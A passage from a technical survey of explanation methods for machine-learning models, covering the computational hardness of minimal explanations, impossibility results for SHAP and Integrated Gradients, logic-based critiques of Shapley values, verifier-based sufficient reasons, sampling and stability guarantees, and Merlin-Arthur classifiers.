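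Another way out is to change the definition. Izza and colleagues replace the conditional probability with the joint probability that a random input matches x on S and gets a different decision:

P( Φ(y) ≠ Φ(x) and y_S = x_S ) ≤ ε

Fixing more features can only lower this number, so removing features one at a time works. On decision trees with up to 9,969 nodes, each explanation took at most 0.71 seconds on average. Anchor, a heuristic method that uses sampling to look for similar rules, took up to 10.6 seconds on average.

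The weakness is that the joint probability also falls when the features are irrelevant. A random input matches any five yes-or-no features with probability 1/32, or about 0.03, so any five such features pass at ε = 0.05, whether or not they affect the decision. In the experiments on the kddcup data set, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 shortened the average explanation from 11.4 features to 2.8, but the share of matching inputs with the same prediction fell from 100% to 38.7%. Anchor's share on that data set was even lower, at 23.1%.

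Koriche and colleagues use k weighted features as the explanation instead of a plain set, and prove that finding the best such explanation for a neural network is also NP^PP-hard. They then minimise an ordinary prediction error, which is easier to estimate, and prove that the error they care about is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times as large. The parameter σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around x. For k = 5, the factor is 32 when the inputs are uniform and 1.9 when σ = 2, where each feature keeps its original value with probability 0.88. The guarantee is therefore useful only for inputs close to x.

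### A hardness proof followed by a heuristic

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, present the hardness results and a practical method in the same paper. They measure how much randomising the features outside S changes the model score:

D(S) = E[ ½ (s(x) − s(y))² ]

They call this the distortion, and the size of S the rate, by analogy with file compression. For a yes-or-no classifier, a set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. For the approved loan applicant, the distortion is 0.19 with nothing fixed, 0.125 with income fixed, and 0 with income and savings fixed.

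After proving that no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest set, Macdonald and colleagues turn to a heuristic for neural networks, called Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE). It differs from the exact problem in three ways:

- Each feature gets a relevance between 0 and 1 instead of being in or out of the set. A pixel with relevance 0.3 becomes a mixture of 30% original and 70% random value.
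- The method doesn't compute the distortion exactly. It treats the activity in each layer as normally distributed and passes the mean and variance on to the next layer.
- Gradient descent minimises the distortion plus a penalty on total relevance. It stops where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best solution.

Each of these steps is reasonable, but none comes with a bound on how far the result is from the smallest relevant set.

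Macdonald and colleagues evaluated RDE with a form of the insertion test that starts from a random image and measures how quickly the distortion falls as the original pixels are inserted. They used 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 512 random fillings each, and 50 colour photographs from STL-10, with 64 each. They compared RDE with seven other methods, including SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with RDE. On the photographs, it fell fastest with RDE only for the first few pixels, and other methods did better later. They expected this because the penalty makes RDE concentrate on a few pixels.

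RDE had an advantage in this test because it minimises the kind of distortion the test measures. Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM, which trains on the insertion curve, has a similar advantage. The comparison still shows that RDE reduces distortion more than its rivals when only a few pixels are fixed, but it doesn't show how close RDE's sets are to the smallest possible.

Macdonald and colleagues write that the hardness results justify the use of heuristics. The results are a good reason to give up on an efficient exact algorithm that works for every network, but they aren't evidence that a particular heuristic works well. Researchers could test RDE on small networks. With 20 inputs there are only 1,048,576 possible sets, so they could try them all, estimate each one's distortion by sampling, and compare the best set with the one RDE finds. The smallest images in the experiments had 784 pixels,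 far too many for this check.

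## What cannot be inferred from attribution values

Integrated Gradients and SHAP provably satisfy certain axioms, but users often infer more from the attribution values than the axioms guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one cannot in general infer from a positive attribution for income that a higher income would raise the score, or from an attribution near zero that the model ignores the feature. The paper cites a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results.

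### One attribution, two opposite models

Suppose a model has one input t, the baseline is 0 and the input to explain is x = 1. We compare two models:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 3 − 2t after that

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, the sum-to-output axiom requires its attribution to be 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients gets this value for g by averaging a gradient of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second. But raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8.

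Conversely, models that behave identically near x can have different attributions. Suppose a third model equals g from t = 0.5 onwards but falls linearly from 6 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 0.5. It behaves like g near x, but its attribution is 1 − 6 = −5.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this freedom is general. For any attribution value and any behaviour near x, some model has both. The proof needs two assumptions:

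- The baseline, which can be one input or a whole dataset, gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in the chosen way near x and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

The result covers every method that satisfies the sum-to-output axiom and a second axiom, linearity. Linearity, as the paper defines it, requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. This extends the one-feature example to many features, because a model may depend on only one of them.

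### The user's question as a test

To say what "no better than guessing" means, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Here the null hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative is that it lowers the output. The user sees the attribution φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ). Two numbers measure how well this works:

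specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models for which the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models for which the alternative is true

Both are worst cases, as in ordinary statistics, where a test must control its errors whatever the true state of the world. Suppose that a user who sees an attribution of 1 rejects with probability 0.7. The user is then right about g 70% of the time and right about f 30% of the time. Whatever probability the user picks, the two figures add up to 1, so

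specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already meets the theorem's bound exactly, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee anything better. This applies to any question about how the output varies with one feature near x, even if there is a limit on how steep the model can be.

Any short summary of a complicated model loses information, so we should expect some different models to share an attribution. The theorem also shows that, whatever respect the user asks about, there are two models that share an attribution but differ in that respect. It does not establish how often this happens in practice.

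Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over very simple models. One family is f(t) = at² − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and x = 1. If the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope at x is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of the models. The paper gives a range of 25% to 50% for any baseline with a mean square between 1/2 and 1, but this range holds only under a further condition on the mean. For example, if every baseline value is 0.8, the mean square is 0.64 and the signs differ for only 2% of the models.

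### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the model on 20 altered copies. They used the outputs to determine whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone.

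SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. The image result is weak evidence about how people use heat maps, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at regions.

Some of the failures on the first question arose because the experiment took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, a reading that Bilodeau and colleagues say matches published applications. But for a linear model with weight w, Integrated Gradients gives w × (x − baseline). An applicant whose income is below the baseline therefore gets a negative attribution for income even if earning more would raise the score. The tabular data were centred on zero, so with a zero baseline this reading gets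 the direction wrong for every below-average value, even in a linear model. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline removes the problem, and Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline. Dividing each attribution by x − baseline would have made the test fairer. The theorem is unaffected, because it covers any way of processing the attribution.

### Asking the model directly

The true answers in the experiment came from running the model, which anyone with access to it can do. Running it 20 times for each of ten features takes 200 runs. With the settings used for the tables, Kernel SHAP gave worse answers and needed up to 100 × 500 = 50,000 runs to explain one input.

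Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such procedure. The user wants to know whether the output stays constant as a feature moves up to δ from its current value, or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The procedure tries n random values and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, then

specificity = 1

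sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The procedure works because if a model of limited steepness changes by ε at one point, it must also change a little at nearby points, and a random value is likely to land among them. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If the largest change is at the end of the range, nearby points lie on only one side of it, and the same sensitivity takes about 11 runs.

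The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. Replacing 0.4 with 0.4¹⁰ in the formula gives a similar figure, about 22,000, and the same calculation for 20 features gives about 210 million. The user also needs a value for L, which is hard to find for a large network, and has to decide in advance which changes matter. Direct querying is therefore a good substitute for attributions when the question is about one feature or a few, but it is impractical for arbitrary changes to a whole photograph.

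### Features that cannot affect the decision

The impossibility theorem requires features with more than a few possible values. For yes-or-no features, the main criticism comes from researchers who define explanations using logic. Their basic unit is the minimal sufficient reason, a set of features whose values guarantee the decision and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

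The loan classifier already shows the conflict with Shapley values. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is income and savings, so debts are irrelevant, but their Shapley value is −5/24. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, looked for worse cases, in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one. One of their examples has four features:

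| x₂x₃x₄ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 1. The features x₂, x₃ and x₄ form the only minimal set whose values guarantee this output, so x₁ is irrelevant. We find its Shapley value by averaging over the unknown features, as before.

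| How many of x₂, x₃, x₄ are known | Average output, x₁ unknown | Average output, x₁ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13/16 | 5/8 | −3/16 |
| any one | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| any two | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a random order, x₁ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of the last column, −11/64 (about −0.172). The three relevant features get 0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature, x₁, has the largest absolute value.

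The last row of the table shows why the two accounts differ. Once the known features determine the decision, learning another changes nothing, so only sets of features that leave the decision undetermined contribute to a Shapley value.

The −0.172 is defensible. If x₁ were 1, the output would be 1 whatever the other features were, so x₁ = 0 counts against the output and makes it depend on the rest. In the same way, the applicant needs both income and savings only because she has debts. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature has no role in the decision. In a second paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they prove that no minimal set of changes that alters the decision includes an irrelevant feature. The defence and the reply are both true, but the first is about what counted for or against the output and the second is about what is enough to guarantee it.

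A Shapley value of zero is harder to defend when the feature determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model of two yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone fixes the output, so changing only x₂ has no effect. But the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. Learning x₁ first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. The paper also gives continuous models with the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

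The Shapley axioms guarantee that a feature with no influence anywhere in the model gets an attribution of zero. The converse doesn't hold, so a feature that influences the model can also get zero without violating the axioms.

### Repairing the scores

SHAP's value function v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S are known. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames this choice alone for the failures, not the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Létoffé and colleagues use a different function:

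v(S) = 1 if fixing S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

With this function, a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

| Model and input | Values from the expected output | Repaired values |
|---|---|---|
| Loan classifier, (1, 1, 1) | 7/24, 7/24, −5/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Four features, (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.172, 0.120, 0.120, 0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two features, (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |

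The repair loses information too. Repaired values are never negative, so they cannot show that the debts counted against the loan. A set of features that preserves the decision 99.9% of the time gets a value of 0, because it does not guarantee the decision. If only the complete input guarantees the decision, which may happen with an image network that is easy to fool, every feature gets the same value. The repaired values cannot be used to answer Bilodeau and colleagues' question either, since f and g each have a single feature, which gets a value of 1 in both cases.

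Checking whether a set of features guarantees the decision is also hard for complex models. Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, avoids this by checking only a sample of inputs. A set passes if every sampled input that shares its feature values gets the same decision, so it can also pass because hardly any sampled inputs share those values.

A comparison of nuSHAP with the SHAP tool on 11 datasets used a measure of overlap that emphasises the top three features and ranges from 0 for no overlap to close to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.00 on MNIST, 0.37 on a census dataset and 0.84 on the iris flower data. The paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for iris, where random rankings of the four features would average about 0.41. Low overlap also doesn't show which tool is right, because the two measure different things. On MNIST, nuSHAP took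 49 seconds per input on average and SHAP took 281, although SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

### How often the rankings conflict

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens in about 105,000 of the 1,048,576 pairs of function and input, or 10%. Every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one, as in the four-feature example, in about 0.15% of pairs.

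More conflicts appeared in trained models. For decision trees trained on six datasets, the share of inputs with a conflict ranged from 3% to 59%, and was 31% overall. No relevant feature in these trees had an attribution value of exactly zero. All six datasets come from artificial logical rules, such as parity, so they may not be typical.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* adds two published decision trees. The tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease has conflicts for 151 of 768 inputs (20%), and the tree for classifying melons as ripe or unripe has them for 82 of 486 (17%). In four decision diagrams built from public datasets, conflicts occur for 11.5% to 32% of inputs.

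These shares give equal weight to every combination of feature values, or to every one in a random sample, including many that may never occur in a real patient. They also include some rankings that a user might accept. In one case, the tree diagnoses the disease in a patient over five who has no petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin that are a warning sign. Age and the absence of vomiting are enough for the diagnosis, as are age and a rural home. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its value is −0.143, compared with 0.045 each for vomiting and home. A doctor could reasonably want to know that the absence of spots counted against the diagnosis.

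Létoffé and colleagues say that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP should be reassessed. That seems right for studies that took a small value to mean a feature had no effect, but less so for studies that used the values only as average changes in expected output. Other researchers have also asked for a clearer interpretation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) says that reading them as importance "remains ambiguous".

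The approximations people use add a further problem because they can order features differently from the exact Shapley values. On the six artificial datasets, the SHAP tool's order matched the exact one for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

### What users can still infer

If the model is linear, dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution or interventional Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline gives the feature's weight, which determines the effect of a change of any size. This fails only when the feature's value equals its baseline, because the attribution is then zero whatever the weight.

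The gradient is reliable for very small changes to x in any model that has a gradient there. In the example, it is 1 for f and −2 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are much less sensitive to it, if the neighbourhood is small enough. Methods that satisfy the two axioms have no such guarantee, however small the neighbourhood, because they still depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline.

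Knowing more about the model can also help. If a one-feature model is monotone, so that it never both rises and falls, an attribution of 1 at x = 1 with baseline 0 implies that raising the input cannot lower the output. This rules out g. The inference also depends on monotonicity, so the user needs independent evidence of it, such as a constraint imposed during training.

All of these inferences are about one trained model. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as income in dollars and in euros, retraining can shift the model's reliance from one to the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the feature with the highest SHAP value in 68% of 77 public datasets. The SHAP values can be correct for both models, but a bank that retrains its model every month cannot assume that last month's top feature still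 ranks first.

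## Explanation methods that come with guarantees

Most methods with provable guarantees return a subset of the input features, called a rationale, instead of a score for every feature. Each rationale comes with a claim about it that is either true or false. The strongest such claim is that the rationale is a sufficient reason, which means that the values of its features guarantee the model's decision whatever values the other features take.

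### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

The standard algorithm frees one feature at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free the next feature, along with any freed earlier, and ask a solver whether some setting of the free features changes the decision.
3. If no setting does, leave the feature free. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
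4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

For the loan classifier's approved applicant (1, 1, 1), who has income, savings and debts, the run looks like this:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | savings, debts | yes, at (0, 1, 1) | keep income |
| Savings | income, debts | yes, at (1, 0, 1) | keep savings |
| Debts | income, savings | no | free debts |

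The explanation consists of two features, income and savings. The run also produces two examples of refused applicants, each showing how this applicant could have been refused.

The order in which we free the features can change which sufficient reason the algorithm finds. An applicant with income, savings and no debts, (1, 1, 0), has two sufficient reasons. The algorithm ends with "no debts" if we free income first, and with "income and savings" if we free debts first. Both are correct, but each run finds only one.

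Checking whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason is much easier than checking whether it belongs to at least one. Huang and colleagues prove that a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision. Income and savings both pass this test for (1, 1, 1), but no feature passes it for (1, 1, 0). Checking whether a feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason is NP-hard even for monotone models, and an auditor must solve this harder problem to find out whether race played any part in a decision.

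Deletion is useful even for decision trees because, as Izza and colleagues point out, the path an input takes through a tree can be longer than a sufficient reason. The loan tree tests debts first, so the path for (1, 1, 1) includes debts, which the deletion algorithm removes.

### Asking a neural-network verifier

For a neural network, the solver in step 2 is a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs between 0 and 1, in which the network assigns (0, 1, 1) to class 2. If the last two inputs are fixed at 1 and the first can vary, a hidden neuron with weights 2, 2 and 1 has a value between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives class 1 a score between 15 and 22 and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. Class 2 scores higher for every value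 of the first input, so the last two inputs are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

Ranges computed this way may be too wide but are never too narrow, so an overlap doesn't prove that some input changes the decision. An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example according to whether a neuron is active, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature in the explanation, which is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

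*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) measured this trade-off on MNIST digits. Explanations averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds with an exact verifier, compared with 331 pixels and 106 seconds with bounds alone. Freeing the least sensitive pixels first also made explanations smaller; with the exact verifier, a random order gave 294 pixels.

VeriX limits how far the free features can move. A set S passes if

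f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′_S = x_S and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each i outside S

On MNIST, ε was 5% of the range from black to white. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, instead let the free pixels take any value. Their networks were correspondingly small, with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and some runs still timed out after an hour.

Bassan and Katz also bound how far an explanation is from the smallest possible one. If changing one pixel alone can alter the decision, that pixel belongs to every sufficient reason. If changing a pair can alter it, every sufficient reason contains at least one of the two. Counting these gives a lower bound on the explanation's size. If an explanation has seven features and the lower bound is five, it is at most 1.4 times the smallest possible size. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the lower bound is two, so no explanation is smaller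 than income and savings. After an hour, the average ratio of explanation size to lower bound was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on clothing pictures. This is consistent with the hardness results, which rule out guaranteeing a good ratio in advance for every network, because this ratio is computed afterwards for a single input.

### Running times and network sizes

Later work mostly aims to make fewer or easier queries to the verifier. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which tests half of the remaining pixels at once and splits the half only if the test fails. On a convolutional MNIST network, this cut the time from 399 to 46 seconds and gave the same explanations. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike, so that any set of features proved sufficient for the smaller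 network is also sufficient for the original. This reduced computation time by 36% to 56%.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels together. Checking each pixel separately first would not make this safe. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), for example, freeing income alone or debts alone cannot change the approval, but freeing both allows (0, 1, 1), which the bank refuses. FAME therefore bounds how much freeing each pixel could shift the scores towards a rival class, and frees pixels as long as the sum of their bounds stays within the predicted class's margin. If the margin is 1 and the bounds for three pixels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the first two can be freed together, but adding the third would exceed the margin.

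*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses the case splits from one question when answering the next. The paper's largest network has about 230,000 activations (neurons that can switch on or off) and 17 million parameters.

| Method | Data and network | Average explanation size | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | MNIST, convolutional | 101 | 42 seconds |
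| VeriX+ | traffic signs, convolutional | 356 | 4 minutes |
| FAME | MNIST, convolutional | 122 | 6 seconds |
| FAME | traffic signs, convolutional | 322 | 7 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 230,000 activations | 452 | 4 hours |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 230,000 activations | 731 | 7 hours |

These rows come from different networks, computers and values of ε, so they show the scale but can't be used to rank the methods. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on their own MNIST network, it took 57 seconds and returned 160 pixels. On one of their four networks, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+, at 333 pixels against 313, although they describe FAME's as consistently smaller. FAME also needs a final pass with an exact verifier to prove that every remaining pixel is necessary. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, this pass raised the average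 time to 138 seconds and removed no pixels.

The last two rows average only three images each. More seriously, the verifier never found an input that changed the decision in those rows, so it did not prove that any of the features was necessary. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose sorting features into those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier found a change of decision, and those left undecided. Later queries to the verifier let the undecided features vary too, which makes changes of decision easier to find. On MNIST, this gave 207 features with a proven change and 249 undecided ones, in 74 minutes instead of four hours. A feature with a proven change is not necessarily indispensable, because the change may also have depended on undecided features.

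Verification is getting faster. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports running the same analyses on networks with 3 and 14 times as many neurons as before. But according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), published the same month, verifiers "still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks".

Using a simpler model helps more. A neural additive model computes a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results, so a verifier can examine each feature on its own. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier calls from at least one per feature to a number that grows logarithmically with the number of features. If the model also includes interactions between features, even interactions that each involve only a few features, finding a smallest sufficient reason is provably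 hard again.

### Are sufficient reasons too large or too unrealistic?

An explanation can be large because the model relies on many pixels, although a set of 452 out of 784 pixels is hard to call an explanation. Wu, Wu and Barrett found that a digit network relies on black background pixels as well as white strokes, because white in the wrong place would turn a 2 into another digit. Size can also indicate whether a prediction is likely to be correct. For one MNIST network, VeriX+ explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. For a network trained to resist adversarial changes, explanations of correct predictions averaged only 128 pixels.

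This reply works only if the verifier finishes. When it times out, the size of the explanation depends as much on the verifier's limits as on the network's behaviour.

Grouping pixels also helps runs finish in time. When Bassan and Katz divided images into segments and freed whole segments, no run reached the one-hour limit. They consider these explanations easier to understand, but they judged this from examples and did not test it with users. The explanations also cover more pixels in total.

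The objection about unrealistic inputs is harder to answer. A sufficient reason in the strict sense must hold even for images of pure noise and applicants who could not exist. If taxes are always 0.4 × income, an explanation should not have to hold for an applicant with high taxes and no income. With tabular data, the analyst can give the solver this rule, but nobody has a formula for which photographs are realistic. Excluding impossible inputs never makes a smallest explanation larger and may make it smaller.

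The usual substitute is to bound the changes by ε, since an image within 5% of a real one still looks real. But the choice of ε then largely determines the explanation. For one handwritten 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett found that every pixel was irrelevant when ε was 1%. They suggest showing how the explanation changes with ε and letting the user choose.

A small ε also changes what it means for a pixel to be left out of the explanation. The pixel can change by 5% without altering the decision, but blackening it might still alter it. In the loan example, where every feature is 0 or 1, any ε below 1 allows no change at all, so the empty set counts as an explanation of every decision. Bounded explanations are therefore good evidence about robustness to small disturbances, such as a change in brightness, but poor evidence about which features the model uses.

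### Guarantees from sampling

If finding features that always fix the model's decision takes too much computation, an evaluator can settle for features that usually do. Anchors, which the developers of LIME introduced in 2018, looks for a small set of features that keeps the decision unchanged in, say, 95% of random alterations to the rest. That percentage is the set's precision. Izza and colleagues note that precision is the same probability used to define a δ-relevant set, except that the random inputs are drawn differently.

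Sampling can estimate precision for a model of any size. If n independent alterations all leave the decision unchanged, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so a thousand such samples give a bound of about 0.3%. The samples must be drawn after the feature set is chosen, because a search that tries many sets will find some that did well by luck.

Wu, Wu and Barrett tested 100 anchors for MNIST and 100 for traffic signs by overlaying each one on other images from the same collection. They counted an anchor as robust only if the prediction never changed.

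| Alterations per anchor | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST anchors that survived | 85 | 52 | 40 | 37 |
| Traffic-sign anchors that survived | 72 | 23 | 16 | 15 |

These numbers don't show that Anchors failed to meet its precision guarantee. If an anchor has exactly 95% precision, the model's prediction stays the same across 10 independent alterations 60% of the time, and across 100 only 0.6% of the time. For more than half of the MNIST anchors, the prediction stayed the same across all 100, so many of them were much more precise than 95%.

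Most anchors were not sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check anchors against all small changes, and only 25% passed on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, whereas the researchers' verified explanations took between two minutes and almost three hours.

Sampling guarantees are weak for images, partly because rare failures are hard to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, while someone who wants to fool the model needs only one bad input. The guarantees also depend on how the inputs are drawn. Blanc, Lange and Tan's 2021 decision-tree guarantee, for example, holds only for most inputs drawn uniformly at random. The 70,000 digits in MNIST are such a small share of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels that a method could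 fail on every digit and still succeed on 99% of all such images.

Bounds can also grow too quickly with the size of the explanation. With σ = 2, the error factor in Koriche and colleagues' guarantee is 1.9 for five features but would be about 325,000 for 100 pixels.

### Certified stability under masking

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows how to prove that an individual rationale is stable. A rationale is stable if revealing further features doesn't change the class the model predicts from the rationale alone. This stability is proved for each rationale, unlike sensitivity scores, which evaluators estimate by perturbing the input.

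For the loan classifier, we set hidden features to 0. If we reveal only the applicant's income, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the bank approves. Income alone is not stable, because revealing debts as well gives (1, 0, 1), which the bank refuses. Income and savings together are stable, because the bank approves whether or not debts are also revealed.

Trying every addition is impossible for an image, so the method changes the classifier. Each revealed feature survives with probability λ and is otherwise blanked out, and the smoothed classifier averages the original's scores over these random masks. Now reveal r more features. With probability at least 1 − rλ, none of them survives, and the original classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before. For scores between 0 and 1, the average can therefore change by at most rλ. If the leading class is ahead by a gap g, it stays ahead as long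 as

r < g / (2λ)

With g = 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the certificate covers two additional features. Even with the maximum gap of 1, it would cover only three. Lowering λ extends the guarantee but hides more of the input from the classifier. To cover 1,000 additional pixels in a 224 × 224 image, λ must be below 1/2,000, which leaves the classifier about 25 pixels. Using large patches as features instead of single pixels makes these numbers more manageable, but the explanation becomes coarser.

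The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original, so it is useful to an auditor only if the organisation deploys the smoothed version. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the guarantee so that it can apply to an existing classifier. It uses sampling to estimate the share of random additions of up to r features that leave the class unchanged. By a standard bound, 150 samples give an estimate within 0.1 of the true share with 90% confidence. For income alone in the loan example, the share is two out of three if each possible addition is equally likely. As with Anchors, a high share doesn't rule out a harmful exception.

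### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, avoid the problem of explaining an existing network by training a new one whose decisions depend only on a few selected features. The names come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Each of the three players is a program:

- Arthur is the classifier. It receives a piece of the input, such as a few pixels, and answers with a class or "don't know".
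- Merlin selects a piece that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- Morgana selects a piece that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.

Arthur receives only the piece, with no indication of which selector chose it. We therefore know which features it used, but not whether they are informative.

With only Merlin and Arthur, the features Merlin sends may not be informative about the class. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every picture contains both sea and sky. Training could lead the two programs to develop a code in which Merlin sends the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Arthur would then classify every picture correctly, although neither feature indicates the class.

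Morgana makes the code useless by sending the sky from a boat picture, which leads Arthur to answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur must learn to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then succeed only by sending a feature that Morgana cannot find in pictures of the other class, such as the boat itself.

#### What the theorems guarantee

The precision of a feature is the probability that a random input containing the feature belongs to the same class as the input the feature came from. If there are two equally common classes, a useless feature has a precision of 50%.

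Suppose Merlin is fixed, Morgana plays as well as possible, and Arthur is the best classifier against the two. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin's piece does not lead to the correct class or because Morgana's leads to the wrong one. The min-max theorem states that Merlin's features then have 100% precision on some subset containing at least 1 − ε_M of the data.

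The restriction to a subset is essential, as an example with 14 pictures shows:

| Class | Pictures |
|---|---|
| A | six with a single fish, each a different fish; one with all six fruits |
| B | six with a single fruit, each a different fruit; one with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures out of 14, a failure rate of 1/7. But each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so every feature has a precision of 50% and carries no information about the class. Without the crowded pictures, the features determine the class, as the theorem implies.

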